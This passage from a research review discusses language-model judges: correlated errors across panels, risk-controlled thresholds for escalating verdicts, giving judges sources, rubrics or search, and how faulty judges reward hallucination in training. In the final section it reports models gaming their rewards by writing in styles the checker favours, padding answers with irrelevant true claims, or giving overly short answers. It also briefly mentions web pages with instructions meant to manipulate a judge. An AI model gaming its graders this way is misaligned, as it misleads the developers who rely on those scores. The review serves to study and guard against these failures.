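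Models do share many errors, as the section on hallucination showed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence implied, contradicted or left open another, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the standard was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

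effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, flagging about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. But it also flagged 430 correct verdicts, so a person would have had to check 68% of the pairs.

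Some of those "errors" may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about such sentences. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Even highly accurate judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right on 91% to 93% of them, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

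This might make a weak model useful for flagging doubtful verdicts, even if its own vote is unreliable. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so many of the flags would be false alarms, and a small model is unlikely to know a specialist fact that all the leading models lack.

A low correlation between judges' votes does not prove that the judges are independent. When Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels to simulate a group of judges failing together, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, while the majority became less reliable. They also gave less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors, but this never clearly beat a simple rule requiring 75% of the judges to agree, and in one test it was 3.3 points worse.

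In the dental hygiene study by DeShong and colleagues, some hallucinations were reported by only one judge. A majority vote would discard those reports, while a rule that sends every disagreement to an expert would keep them.

### Accepting or escalating a verdict

Each of these signals gives a number, and the user still has to decide how high it must be. Selective evaluation is a method for making that decision with a known risk. The user accepts a verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise escalates it, meaning that a stronger judge or a person decides. The version from Jung and colleagues works as follows:

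1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, α, and the acceptable chance that the method will fail to achieve it, δ.
2. Run the judge on a sample of answers with expert labels, and record each verdict and its confidence.
3. Start with a strict threshold. Count the verdicts that reach it and the mistakes among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps for as long as the upper bound stays at or below α, and keep the last threshold that passes.
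5. Accept new verdicts that reach this threshold and escalate the rest.

The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, accepted verdicts will agree with the human label at least 1 − α of the time. The upper bound in step 3 is the highest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes, or fewer, would still occur with probability δ. Testing many thresholds on the same labels would normally increase the risk that a bad one passes by chance. Here the user stops at the first failure, so they can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

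Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted verdicts is under 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no mistakes in n labelled verdicts would be 0.95 to the power n. That is 5.1% for 58 verdicts and 4.8% for 59, so the user needs to label at least 59 accepted verdicts if none is a mistake. The user needs at least 93 if one is a mistake and 124 if two are.

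These are minimums. A judge that is wrong on 2% of its accepted verdicts meets the standard, but it has only about a 30% chance of getting 59 right in a row, so a user with just enough labels would usually reject it. The procedure also fails at its first step if the strictest threshold leaves fewer than 59 verdicts. The invented judge would fail even with a signal that kept only the 60 questions it can answer, because its 7 mistakes on them would put the upper bound on its error rate at about 21%.

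Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries with a chain of three judges, in which a cheap model passed its doubtful cases to a more expensive one. They aimed for 90% agreement with people and set δ at 10%, using 500 labels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method reached the target 91% of the time and accepted 56% of the comparisons. Accepting every verdict to which GPT-4-turbo assigned a probability of at least 90% reached the target only 42% of the time. On chat answers, with an 85% target, the same rule succeeded 0.1% of the time.

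To compute the confidence score, they showed the judge examples of human choices, ran it five times with different examples, and averaged the verdict probabilities. This method, which they call "Simulated Annotators", cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE on chat answers from 0.22 to 0.10. But examples with random labels cut it to 0.11, so most of the improvement seems to have come from varying the prompt and little from imitating people's views.

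The method is sound, but these were tests of preference. The judges escalated comparisons on which people disagreed more, which is sensible when there is no right answer. On a question of fact, experts may all agree while the judge is confidently wrong.

The guarantee also limits the error rate only across all accepted verdicts together. If a candidate is right 96% of the time, a judge that passes every answer has an error rate of 4%, which meets a 5% limit even though the judge catches no wrong answers. A firm mainly concerned about passing wrong answers should run the same test on wrong answers alone and count how often the judge confidently passes one.

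Conformal prediction is a related method that returns a set of verdicts instead of a single one. The user scores each labelled answer by how little probability the judge gave to the expert's verdict, and uses those scores to set a cut-off for new answers. The set may contain "correct", "wrong" or both, and "both" amounts to "cannot judge". If the user asks for 90%, the set will contain the expert's verdict at least 90% of the time on average, but the rate can be lower in some areas. If 60% of questions are familiar and the set always contains the expert's verdict on those, it can miss that verdict on a quarter of the unfamiliar ones and still reach 90% overall.

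### When the questions change

Both guarantees hold only for new data that resembles the labelled sample. Suppose a firm sets its threshold on a sample in which 90% of the questions are familiar to the judge. Accepted verdicts are wrong 2% of the time on those questions and 32% of the time on the rest, where the judge has learned false information. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If the firm then uses the same judge and threshold in a field where 40% of the questions are unfamiliar, the rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 32% = 14%, though the judge's confidence may look the same.

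Jung and colleagues set thresholds on the answers of some chatbots and used them on the answers of others, and the method still reached its targets more than 90% of the time. That is reassuring for a firm that changes the chatbot it is evaluating, but it is little evidence that the thresholds would still work if the subject changed.

Afrin and Shihab had judges grade answers in eight areas, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and code. They used labels from one area to correct the judges' stated probabilities, then applied the correction in another. Platt scaling, a common correction that stretches the probabilities and shifts them up or down, gave worse results than no correction in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, which only stretches them, did so in 13%. Fitting it to just 16 labels from the new area reduced this to 9%. These tasks are not specialist fields, the eight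 judges in the main comparison were small, and each test used only 24 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Such a correction makes the numbers more accurate but does not change their order, so it does not help separate a judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Also, 16 labels are far too few for the 5% guarantee. A new field needs its own threshold, based on at least 59 accepted verdicts.

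Unlabelled answers from the new field cannot replace those labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical fields that look identical to the judge. In one, 25% of the answers are correct, and in the other 75% are. Any method that uses only unlabelled answers must give the same probability for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. Giving more weight to labelled answers that resemble the new ones can help, if such answers exist. In their tests, a simple program could usually separate the old questions from the new ones perfectly by their wording, and the weighting made no difference.

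The most direct protection is to have experts check a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts, as well as the ones it escalated. Verdicts based on confident false beliefs are accepted, and no one would otherwise check them. If the experts find no mistake in a random sample of 59 accepted verdicts, the firm can renew its 5% claim for the questions it currently receives.

### Costs and blind spots

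| Signal | Cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few words of output | Doubts the model can express | Most errors, because judges overstate their confidence |
| "Cannot judge" option | A few words of output | Gaps the judge recognises | Gaps it does not recognise; the user cannot set the threshold |
| Probability of the verdict token | Almost none, if the provider reveals it | Close calls | Errors in reasoning written before the verdict |
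| Probability that the answer is true | One short extra question | Passes that the judge only narrowly favours | False statements that the judge believes |
| Repeated runs | About ten times the normal cost | Verdicts that change by chance | Mistakes the judge repeats |
| Swapped order (pairwise only) | Twice the normal cost | Position bias and some guessing | Half of random guesses; false beliefs about content |
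| Semantic entropy of the judge's own answer | Ten or more extra answers, plus grouping by meaning | Questions to which the judge has no stable answer | Stable wrong answers; false alarms where several answers are right |
| Probe on activations | Little per verdict, but thousands of labels and access to the model | Uncertainty that the judge does not express | Possibly false beliefs that look like true ones internally; untested in unfamiliar fields |
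| Disagreement in a panel | One run for each judge | Errors that at least one judge does not share | False beliefs that all the judges share |

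## Giving the judge the knowledge it lacks

Sending doubtful verdicts to an expert uses up the time the judge was supposed to save. The other option is to give the judge the knowledge it lacks. In the finance study, a correct reference answer provided this knowledge well, but someone has to write a reference for every question, which is impractical for a firm whose clients ask new questions every day. The firm could instead supply source documents, a rubric (written criteria for a good answer), a search tool or extra training in the field.

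| Remedy | What the judge gains | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified reference answer | The right answer to one question | Expert time for every question | The reference is wrong or outdated, or other answers are also good |
| Source documents | The facts or rules behind the answer | Choosing the right passages | The passages are incomplete or outdated, or the judge misapplies them |
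| Expert-written rubric | Required facts and grading standards | Expert time for each question or type of question | It does not cover an error that the expert did not foresee |
| Search and other tools | Facts found on demand, and calculations that a program checks | Several extra steps for each verdict | The judge looks for the wrong thing or trusts a poor source |
| Training on the field | More stored knowledge | Data, computing and new tests | The knowledge goes out of date, or the judge becomes overconfident |

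### Judges with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compares three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the material behind an answer. In one test, the judges looked for errors in a sample from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages and in which human annotators marked the errors. The sample contained 250 answers with errors and 50 without.

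Each judge quoted the text it considered wrong, and a program compared the quotations with the annotators' marks, character by character. The F1 score here combines precision (the share of the quoted text that the annotators had marked) with recall (the share of the marked text that the judge quoted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a tenth of the text were wrong, a judge that quoted the whole text would have a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18.

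The second test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, which pairs claims with documents. The judge decided whether each claim was supported by its document. Its answers were scored against human labels using balanced accuracy, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | Three judges without the source | Three judges with the source |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (F1) | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| LLM-AggreFact (balanced accuracy) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |

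On both tests, the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it. Without the source, the judges scored within about 0.02 of one another on LLM-AggreFact, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash. On RAGTruth answers that contained no errors, judges without the source marked 73% to 80% of the text as wrong. With the source, they still marked 25% to 57%.

### Checking against a source and against the world

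These tests measure whether an answer agrees with a particular document, not whether it is true. One RAGTruth user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that the retrieved passages did not contain enough information, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

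Knowing about building costs would not have helped, because the mistake was about what the passages contained. It is unsurprising, then, that a more capable judge could not make up for the missing source. A more capable judge might still do better on lease accounting, where it may have learned the standard in training. The paper's test on short factual questions is closer to grading for truth, and there the relevant knowledge greatly improved the judge's verdicts.

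A judge with a source can also approve a false answer because the source is wrong. Suppose a firm gives the judge its own lease manual, written under the old standard, IAS 17. An answer that keeps a five-year office lease off the balance sheet will agree with the manual, so the judge will probably approve it. Someone still has to check that the source is correct and current.

### Choosing what to show the judge

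An irrelevant document can be worse than none. On RAGTruth, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer when it had no source document. The right source reduced this to 7.5, while a source from another item increased it to 20.9. The judge also found more of the real errors with the wrong document than with none, probably because it flagged more overall.

The judge needs only a small part of the right source. When given only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source on average, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text and raised slightly more false alarms. Mixing the source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors.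 These counts are less certain than the figures in the table, because another language model decided which complaints matched the marked errors.

Long documents are harder for a judge to use. On summaries of long texts, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. For the question about Abigail's telephones, the judge would probably do better with the paragraphs on exemptions than with all of IFRS 16, but whoever chooses those paragraphs must know that the exemptions matter.

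Giving the judge a reference answer as well as the source can make its verdicts worse when there are many good answers. On news summaries, one judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565 with no help, 0.769 with the article, and 0.618 with the article and a human-written reference summary. Adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. The judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference as errors, although a faithful summary can include them. On questions with one right answer, adding the reference improved the verdicts.

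The researchers tested 81 predictions they had recorded in advance, and only 32 met their thresholds. Most of the quantitative predictions from the paper's theory of regulation failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge that has a reference may still follow its stored knowledge instead. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this on four sets of short factual questions by replacing correct references with false ones. In random swaps, the false reference was an answer of the same type taken from another question, such as one person in place of another. In plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

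The judges then graded two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the false reference. They had to grade against whichever reference they were given, so with a false reference they should have accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. The study tested 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The table shows how often six of them accepted answers that matched a false reference on SciQ, a set of science questions. With the correct references, all six accepted at least 96% of matching answers.

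| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3 30B | 15% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 76% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 100% |

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched a random false reference. It did worst on science questions and best on PopQA, where it still rejected 57% of such answers.

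Stored knowledge seems to be what keeps judges from following false references. When a judge's own wrong answer was used as the false reference, the judge graded about as well as it did with the original reference. Judges also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, perhaps because their stored knowledge of those facts was weaker. If so, a judge may readily follow a reference on an obscure point it never learned, but fail to follow one that contradicts an old rule it learned thoroughly.

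False references created by random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ by 48.7 percentage points. Telling the model to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The paper concludes that greater capability does not solve the problem. This is hard to reconcile with its result for GPT-5, which lost only 2.3 points in the same test. But reasoning alone did not prevent large losses, since a small Qwen reasoning model lost 40 points.

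Whether overriding a reference is an error depends on the purpose of the grading. One false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A judge that rejected this answer disobeyed its instructions but was right about the book. In real use, overriding does harm when the reference is correct and the judge's belief is outdated or ignores local practice. It helps when the reference is wrong, as in MT-Bench, where GPT-4's reference answer gave a triangle's area as 0.

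In a specialist field, a judge that overrides references will probably do more harm than good. Suppose the invented judge has a reference for each of its 100 answers, and 5 of the references are wrong, 3 of them on the 60 questions it can answer. If it replaced every reference that conflicted with its own answer, it would correct those 3 but discard 38 correct references on the 40 questions it cannot answer.

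A judge that always follows the reference will make the reference's mistakes instead of its own, so it is probably best to have it grade by the reference and report any disagreement separately. For the invented judge, an expert would have to check about 43 disagreements to find the 5 wrong references. That is a lot of work, but the firm would only have to do it once for references it reuses.

### Official answers in a statute study

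*Beyond Case Law* tests a judge that has official answers to grade against. Its dataset pairs 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety law, collected from a public petition portal, with the National Fire Agency's replies. GPT-4o both answered the questions and graded the answers against these replies. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers in the reliability check, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.74.

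Two of the paper's authors served as raters. They also had the official replies and the relevant provisions, which the paper argues made specialised legal expertise unnecessary. The 88.3% therefore shows that the judge could compare an answer with an official reply much as a careful non-specialist would, but it does not measure the judge's own knowledge of fire-safety law. The study did not test the judge without the replies, so it cannot show how much they helped.

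The judge rejected some correct answers that were more detailed than a short official reply, and it counted the extra detail against them. A longer reference, or an instruction to allow correct additions, might reduce this problem, but a judge that doesn't know the law cannot tell a correct addition from an invented one.

### What an expert rubric adds

A rubric can supply facts, standards or both. For the question about Abigail's lease, "the low-value exemption has no limit on length" is a fact, and "deduct two marks if the answer omits the accrued expense" is a standard. A rubric full of facts works much like a reference answer and takes nearly as much work to write. General standards take less work per question because experts can reuse them, but the judge cannot learn from them which exemption applies.

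There seem to be no direct comparisons of specialist judges with and without expert-written rubrics. The closest evidence is an experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* on 166 RAGTruth answers, in which the judge sometimes received the source, a list of requirements, or both. The source accounted for all of the improvement in recall, which was 32 percentage points. The requirements produced the largest drop in false alarms, about 3.6 fewer per error-free answer. They seem to have helped the judge decide what to report, but not find more errors.

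Giving the judge more detail can increase its false alarms. In a test on instruction following, a list of 25 error types raised the share of errors the judge caught by 7.7 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 19 points.

A rubric can also miss an error that its writer did not foresee. An answer might give the right treatment of Abigail's telephones and then advise her to treat a two-year lease of new cars the same way. That advice is wrong because cars do not count as low-value assets, but the answer would still satisfy every item about the telephones. The rubric should therefore also tell the judge to check any claims the rubric does not cover, and the judge again needs knowledge of the domain to do that.

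### Judges that look for evidence

A judge with a search tool can look for missing facts itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that run checks and use the results to reach a verdict. Some follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result. The researchers examined 34 tool-using judges and found that code execution and search were the most common tools.

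A judge of this kind might grade the wrong answer about Abigail's lease as follows:

1. It separates the claim that no exemption is available from the calculation of $8,030.
2. It searches IFRS 16 for exemptions and finds one for short-term leases and another for low-value assets.
3. It looks up whether telephones qualify as low-value assets.
4. It runs a short program to spread $21,000 over 24 months and gets $7,875 for nine months.
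5. It compares the result with the answer and rejects it.

The first three steps supply missing facts, and the fourth prevents an arithmetic mistake. Each step also takes time and gives the judge another chance to make an error. You et al. warn that a judge may check the wrong claim, find weak evidence or misread a result, and still reach a verdict that appears well supported.

The survey compared judges on general benchmarks and found no consistent advantage for those that carry out extra checks. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, five such judges scored between 42% and 61%, while three reasoning judges that do no extra checks scored between 64% and 68%. These scores are a weak test of whether search helps, because the judges used different underlying models and the best of the five, TIR-Judge, runs code, which does little to supply a missing fact.

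You and colleagues also describe judges built for medicine, law, finance and education, but give no figures for how much gathering evidence improved their verdicts. *CaseFacts* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a language model checked claims about US Supreme Court cases with and without web search. With search, its verdicts were about as accurate as without, and its score for finding the right supporting cases fell from 0.232 to 0.212. The scoring may explain part of the fall, because it penalised any case outside a list of 3,299. Still, there seems to be no good measurement yet of a gain from search on specialist questions. The tests with supplied sources show that the right document helps a judge, but they don't show whether the judge can find that document itself.

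### How searches fail

A search may return an outdated source. South Korea reorganised its fire-safety code in 2022, but *Beyond Case Law* reports that commercial search engines often ranked the old pages first because of the clicks they had accumulated. A judge that relied on the first result would apply the old code, much as if it had learned that code in training.

A search may also miss part of the rule. One question in the study asked how to measure a floor's area when deciding whether it counts as "windowless", which affects the fire equipment it needs. The fire-safety decree uses the term "floor area" but leaves its definition to a building decree that shares few words with the question. The better of two standard search models found only 54% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. Following the citations between provisions raised this to 55%, and the weaker model's figure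 from 49% to 53%.

Incomplete searches made GPT-4o's own answers less likely to pass. As the judge, GPT-4o passed 59% of them when they drew on the right provisions, 44% when they drew on five search results, and 25% when they drew on neither. A judge that used the same search would miss the same provisions.

The judge might also fail to detect the gap. In another test, the researchers withheld one of two linked provisions, so the right response was "cannot be determined". GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, and four other models only 43% to 54%. The models were answering questions in this test, but a judge with the same tendency would base its verdict on only one of the two provisions.

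The hardest failure to fix is not knowing what to search for. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal search system for US bar exam questions, has a model decide whether the search results contain a rule that directly addresses the issue. If they don't, the model writes a new query that names a specific rule, statute or doctrine. This is sensible, but the model has to know or guess the name.

A judge that doubts the wrong answer about Abigail's lease might search for "lease exemption twelve months". It would find the short-term exemption and its real twelve-month limit, and conclude that the answer was right. Searching for "all exemptions for lessees in IFRS 16" would be safer because that query does not depend on the candidate having picked the right rule. A firm can also limit the search to current, approved sources, which protects against outdated pages and web pages with instructions meant to manipulate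 the judge.

### Training on the field

Training could give a judge knowledge it can use without a search, including on questions nobody foresaw. But training requires a large collection of reliable text or labelled verdicts, and the firm has to update and retest the judge whenever the rules change.

There is little evidence that giving judges the knowledge they lack works well. *Beyond Case Law* describes further training of two Qwen3 models on legal text. After training, the models answered more questions correctly, both from memory and when given all the relevant provisions, but they were less likely to recognise that a provision was missing. A judge that changed in the same way would know more law but be more confident when it did not know enough.

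According to research cited in *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval* (2026), judges trained on examples of grading can overfit, meaning that they learn the peculiarities of those examples and do worse on new material. Training is probably most worthwhile when there are many similar questions in a field whose rules rarely change.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the judge lacks. A tester can find out by adding only the relevant rule to the prompt for questions the judge misgrades. If the verdicts become correct, the judge lacked a fact. If they improve only when the prompt also includes a worked solution, it lacked a method. If they still differ from the experts' verdicts with both additions, the experts may be applying a standard that nobody has written down, or the judge may be unable to compare the texts correctly.

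When the judge lacks a fact, the firm should supply the passage that contains it. A verified reference answer is better if the same questions recur and each has one right answer, because it leaves the judge less to work out. When the questions keep changing, searching approved sources is the practical choice, but the firm should test whether the search finds the right passages before relying on the judge's verdicts.

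More documents will probably not help a judge that lacks a method. For example, a judge that knows the rule for low-value leases but cannot apportion the payments needs a worked solution or a program that does the calculation. A stronger judge may also help, especially on questions of moderate difficulty.

For matters of professional judgement, the firm needs a rubric its experts have agreed on. The three examiners who gave the Thai bar essay 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0 would first have to settle how many marks a candidate loses for omitting the decisive section. If they cannot agree, a person should decide those cases, because no document or extra training can give the judge a standard the profession does not have.

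## How a judge that cannot check answers rewards hallucination

When developers use a judge's scores to choose between versions of a model, or train a model on its verdicts, every false answer that the judge accepts counts in the model's favor. A judge that cannot catch falsehoods can therefore lead to a model that produces more of them.

### How a false answer earns a reward

Several of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a grader gives each answer a reward. A formula then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

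advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about Abigail's lease. Two are "I don't know", and two wrongly state that no exemption is available. "I don't know" scores 0, and any other answer scores 1 if the judge passes it and −1 if the judge rejects it.

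| Judge | "I don't know" (two answers) | False claim (two answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the exemption | Reward 0, advantage +1 | Reward −1, advantage −1 |
| Does not know it and passes the claim | Reward 0, advantage −1 | Reward +1, advantage +1 |

Training with the second judge makes the false claim more likely and the honest answer less likely, even if the model is not trying to fool the judge.

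### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Guessing can pay even when the grading is perfect, and Kalai and colleagues see this as a main reason that hallucinations survive post-training.

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores more on average than "I don't know". For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 times, so its average score is about 1/365 instead of 0. A search tool does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores more on average whenever the search fails to settle the question.

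Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one containing falsehoods. This inference is based on the rubric's wording, not on measurements of how judges apply it.

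*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the paper (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

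A faulty judge makes guessing even more attractive. At least four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes pass long wrong answers, even in mathematics. With perfect grading, a guess scores only if it is right. The invented judge passes 62.5% of wrong answers, so a guess with no chance of being right would still score 0.625 on average, about two-thirds of the average score for a correct answer.

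### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, how confident it should be before it answers. The instruction gives a target t, such as 75%. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering pays when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

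The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The first version of the paper gives 2 points for the 75% target, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The 2026 version corrects the penalty to 3.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The main change is to state the penalty in the questions of mainstream benchmarks, because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty.

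Kalai and colleagues tested how stating the scoring rule affected Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard against hallucination: each model answered every question twice and abstained if it found its answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), giving developers a reason not to use it. When the researchers included the rule in the questions, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%, when both were instructed to make their best guess.

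The experiment shows that a stated penalty can change which model or method looks best, but it involved no training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Their grader, GPT-4.1, had the correct answers to compare with, which a judge in a new field often will not have.

### What a faulty judge does to the target

Suppose the judge has a false positive rate f and a false negative rate g. If a candidate's answer has a chance p of being right, the judge passes it with probability:

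p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − g − f)

With the penalty t/(1 − t), answering pays when this probability is above t. Solving for p gives:

p > (t − f) / (1 − g − f)

This holds only if f + g is below 1, meaning the judge passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. The table applies the formula to the invented judge and shows the minimum probability of being correct that makes a candidate answer worth giving.

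| Questions | Target 50% | Target 75% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can answer | 27% | 67% | 91% |
| Judge cannot answer | Always pays | Always pays | Never pays |
| All questions | Always pays | 43% | 94% |

Over all questions, a stated target of 75% has the same effect as a target of 43%. At a target of 50%, answering raises the expected score even for a candidate that is certain to be wrong. On the questions that the judge cannot answer, it passes 80% of answers whether they are right or wrong. This makes f + g exactly 1, so the formula does not apply. On these questions, answering raises the expected score exactly when the target is below 80%, however likely the candidate is to be right.

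A developer who knew the judge's overall error rates could compensate by stating a higher target. With a target of about 84% and a penalty of 5.4 points, answering would be worthwhile once the candidate's true confidence reached 75%. But on questions the judge cannot answer, "I don't know" would then be the best response even for a candidate that knew the answer, because changing the penalty cannot make the reward depend on a fact the judge cannot check.

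The false positive rate may also rise during training, as the candidate learns which kinds of wrong answer pass. If the invented judge's rate rose from 62.5% to 75%, the 75% target would no longer discourage guesses, even those with only a slight chance of being right.

The SimpleQA results show how this could affect a comparison between models. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions under the published grades. It also gives the score each model would get on average if the invented judge graded the same answers at its overall error rates.

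| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini, published grades | GPT-5-mini, published grades | o4-mini, invented judge | GPT-5-mini, invented judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 66.9 | 27.7 |
| 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 | 36.4 | 18.5 |
| 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | −24.7 | 0.3 |

With accurate grades, a penalty of 1 is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. With the hypothetical judge, o4-mini still leads by about 18 points at that penalty, and only the larger penalty reverses the order. A candidate that has no idea of the answer raises its expected score by inventing one whenever the judge's false positive rate, f, is above the confidence target, t. Anyone who uses a confidence target with a judge should therefore set t well above f.

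### Training on a judge's scores

The most direct experiment so far suggests that training on a judge's ratings can increase hallucination slightly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real users' requests that called for facts. In one version, the reward was a judge's rating of the answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. In another, a language model compared the answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward was 1 if the model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

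The table shows hallucination rates after training. For long answers, such as biographies, the rate is the percentage of claims that were false. For short questions, it is the percentage that the model answered incorrectly.

| Reward | 8B, long answers | 8B, short answers | 4B, long answers | 4B, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| Judge's quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
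| Check against web pages | 37.5 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |

Training on the judge's ratings made long answers slightly less accurate and short ones slightly more accurate. These changes are small enough that another training run might not reproduce them. The judge was also rating general quality, so it may have given little weight to errors it could detect. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, and Chen and colleagues conclude that its ratings favored detail over accuracy.

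The check against web pages had a much larger effect. The average number of claims in the 8B model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). Because "I don't know" also earned the full reward, the model learned to give that answer to 55% of the questions in PopQA, one of the short-answer sets. When it had to guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost knowledge.

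This reward has weaknesses too. A false answer still earns 1 if the retrieved pages do not contradict it, which could happen often in a field where search finds the wrong pages. The model also learned to avoid contradictions by giving very short answers when training did too little to keep it close to its original behaviour.

More detailed scores gave models other ways to raise their reward. When Chen and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no check with a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles the checker scored higher. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for the number of supported claims in its answer and raised its reward by adding true but irrelevant ones. Checking facts can therefore reduce hallucination without making an answer more useful.

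### Rewards that spare "I don't know"

Changing the scoring rule can also greatly reduce hallucination when the grader has the right answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with two rewards. Both gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For "I don't know", the first gave −1 and the second gave 0. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents.

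| Model and reward | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, −1 for "I don't know" | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 for "I don't know" | 20.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 61.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, −1 for "I don't know" | 70.6% | 28.6% |
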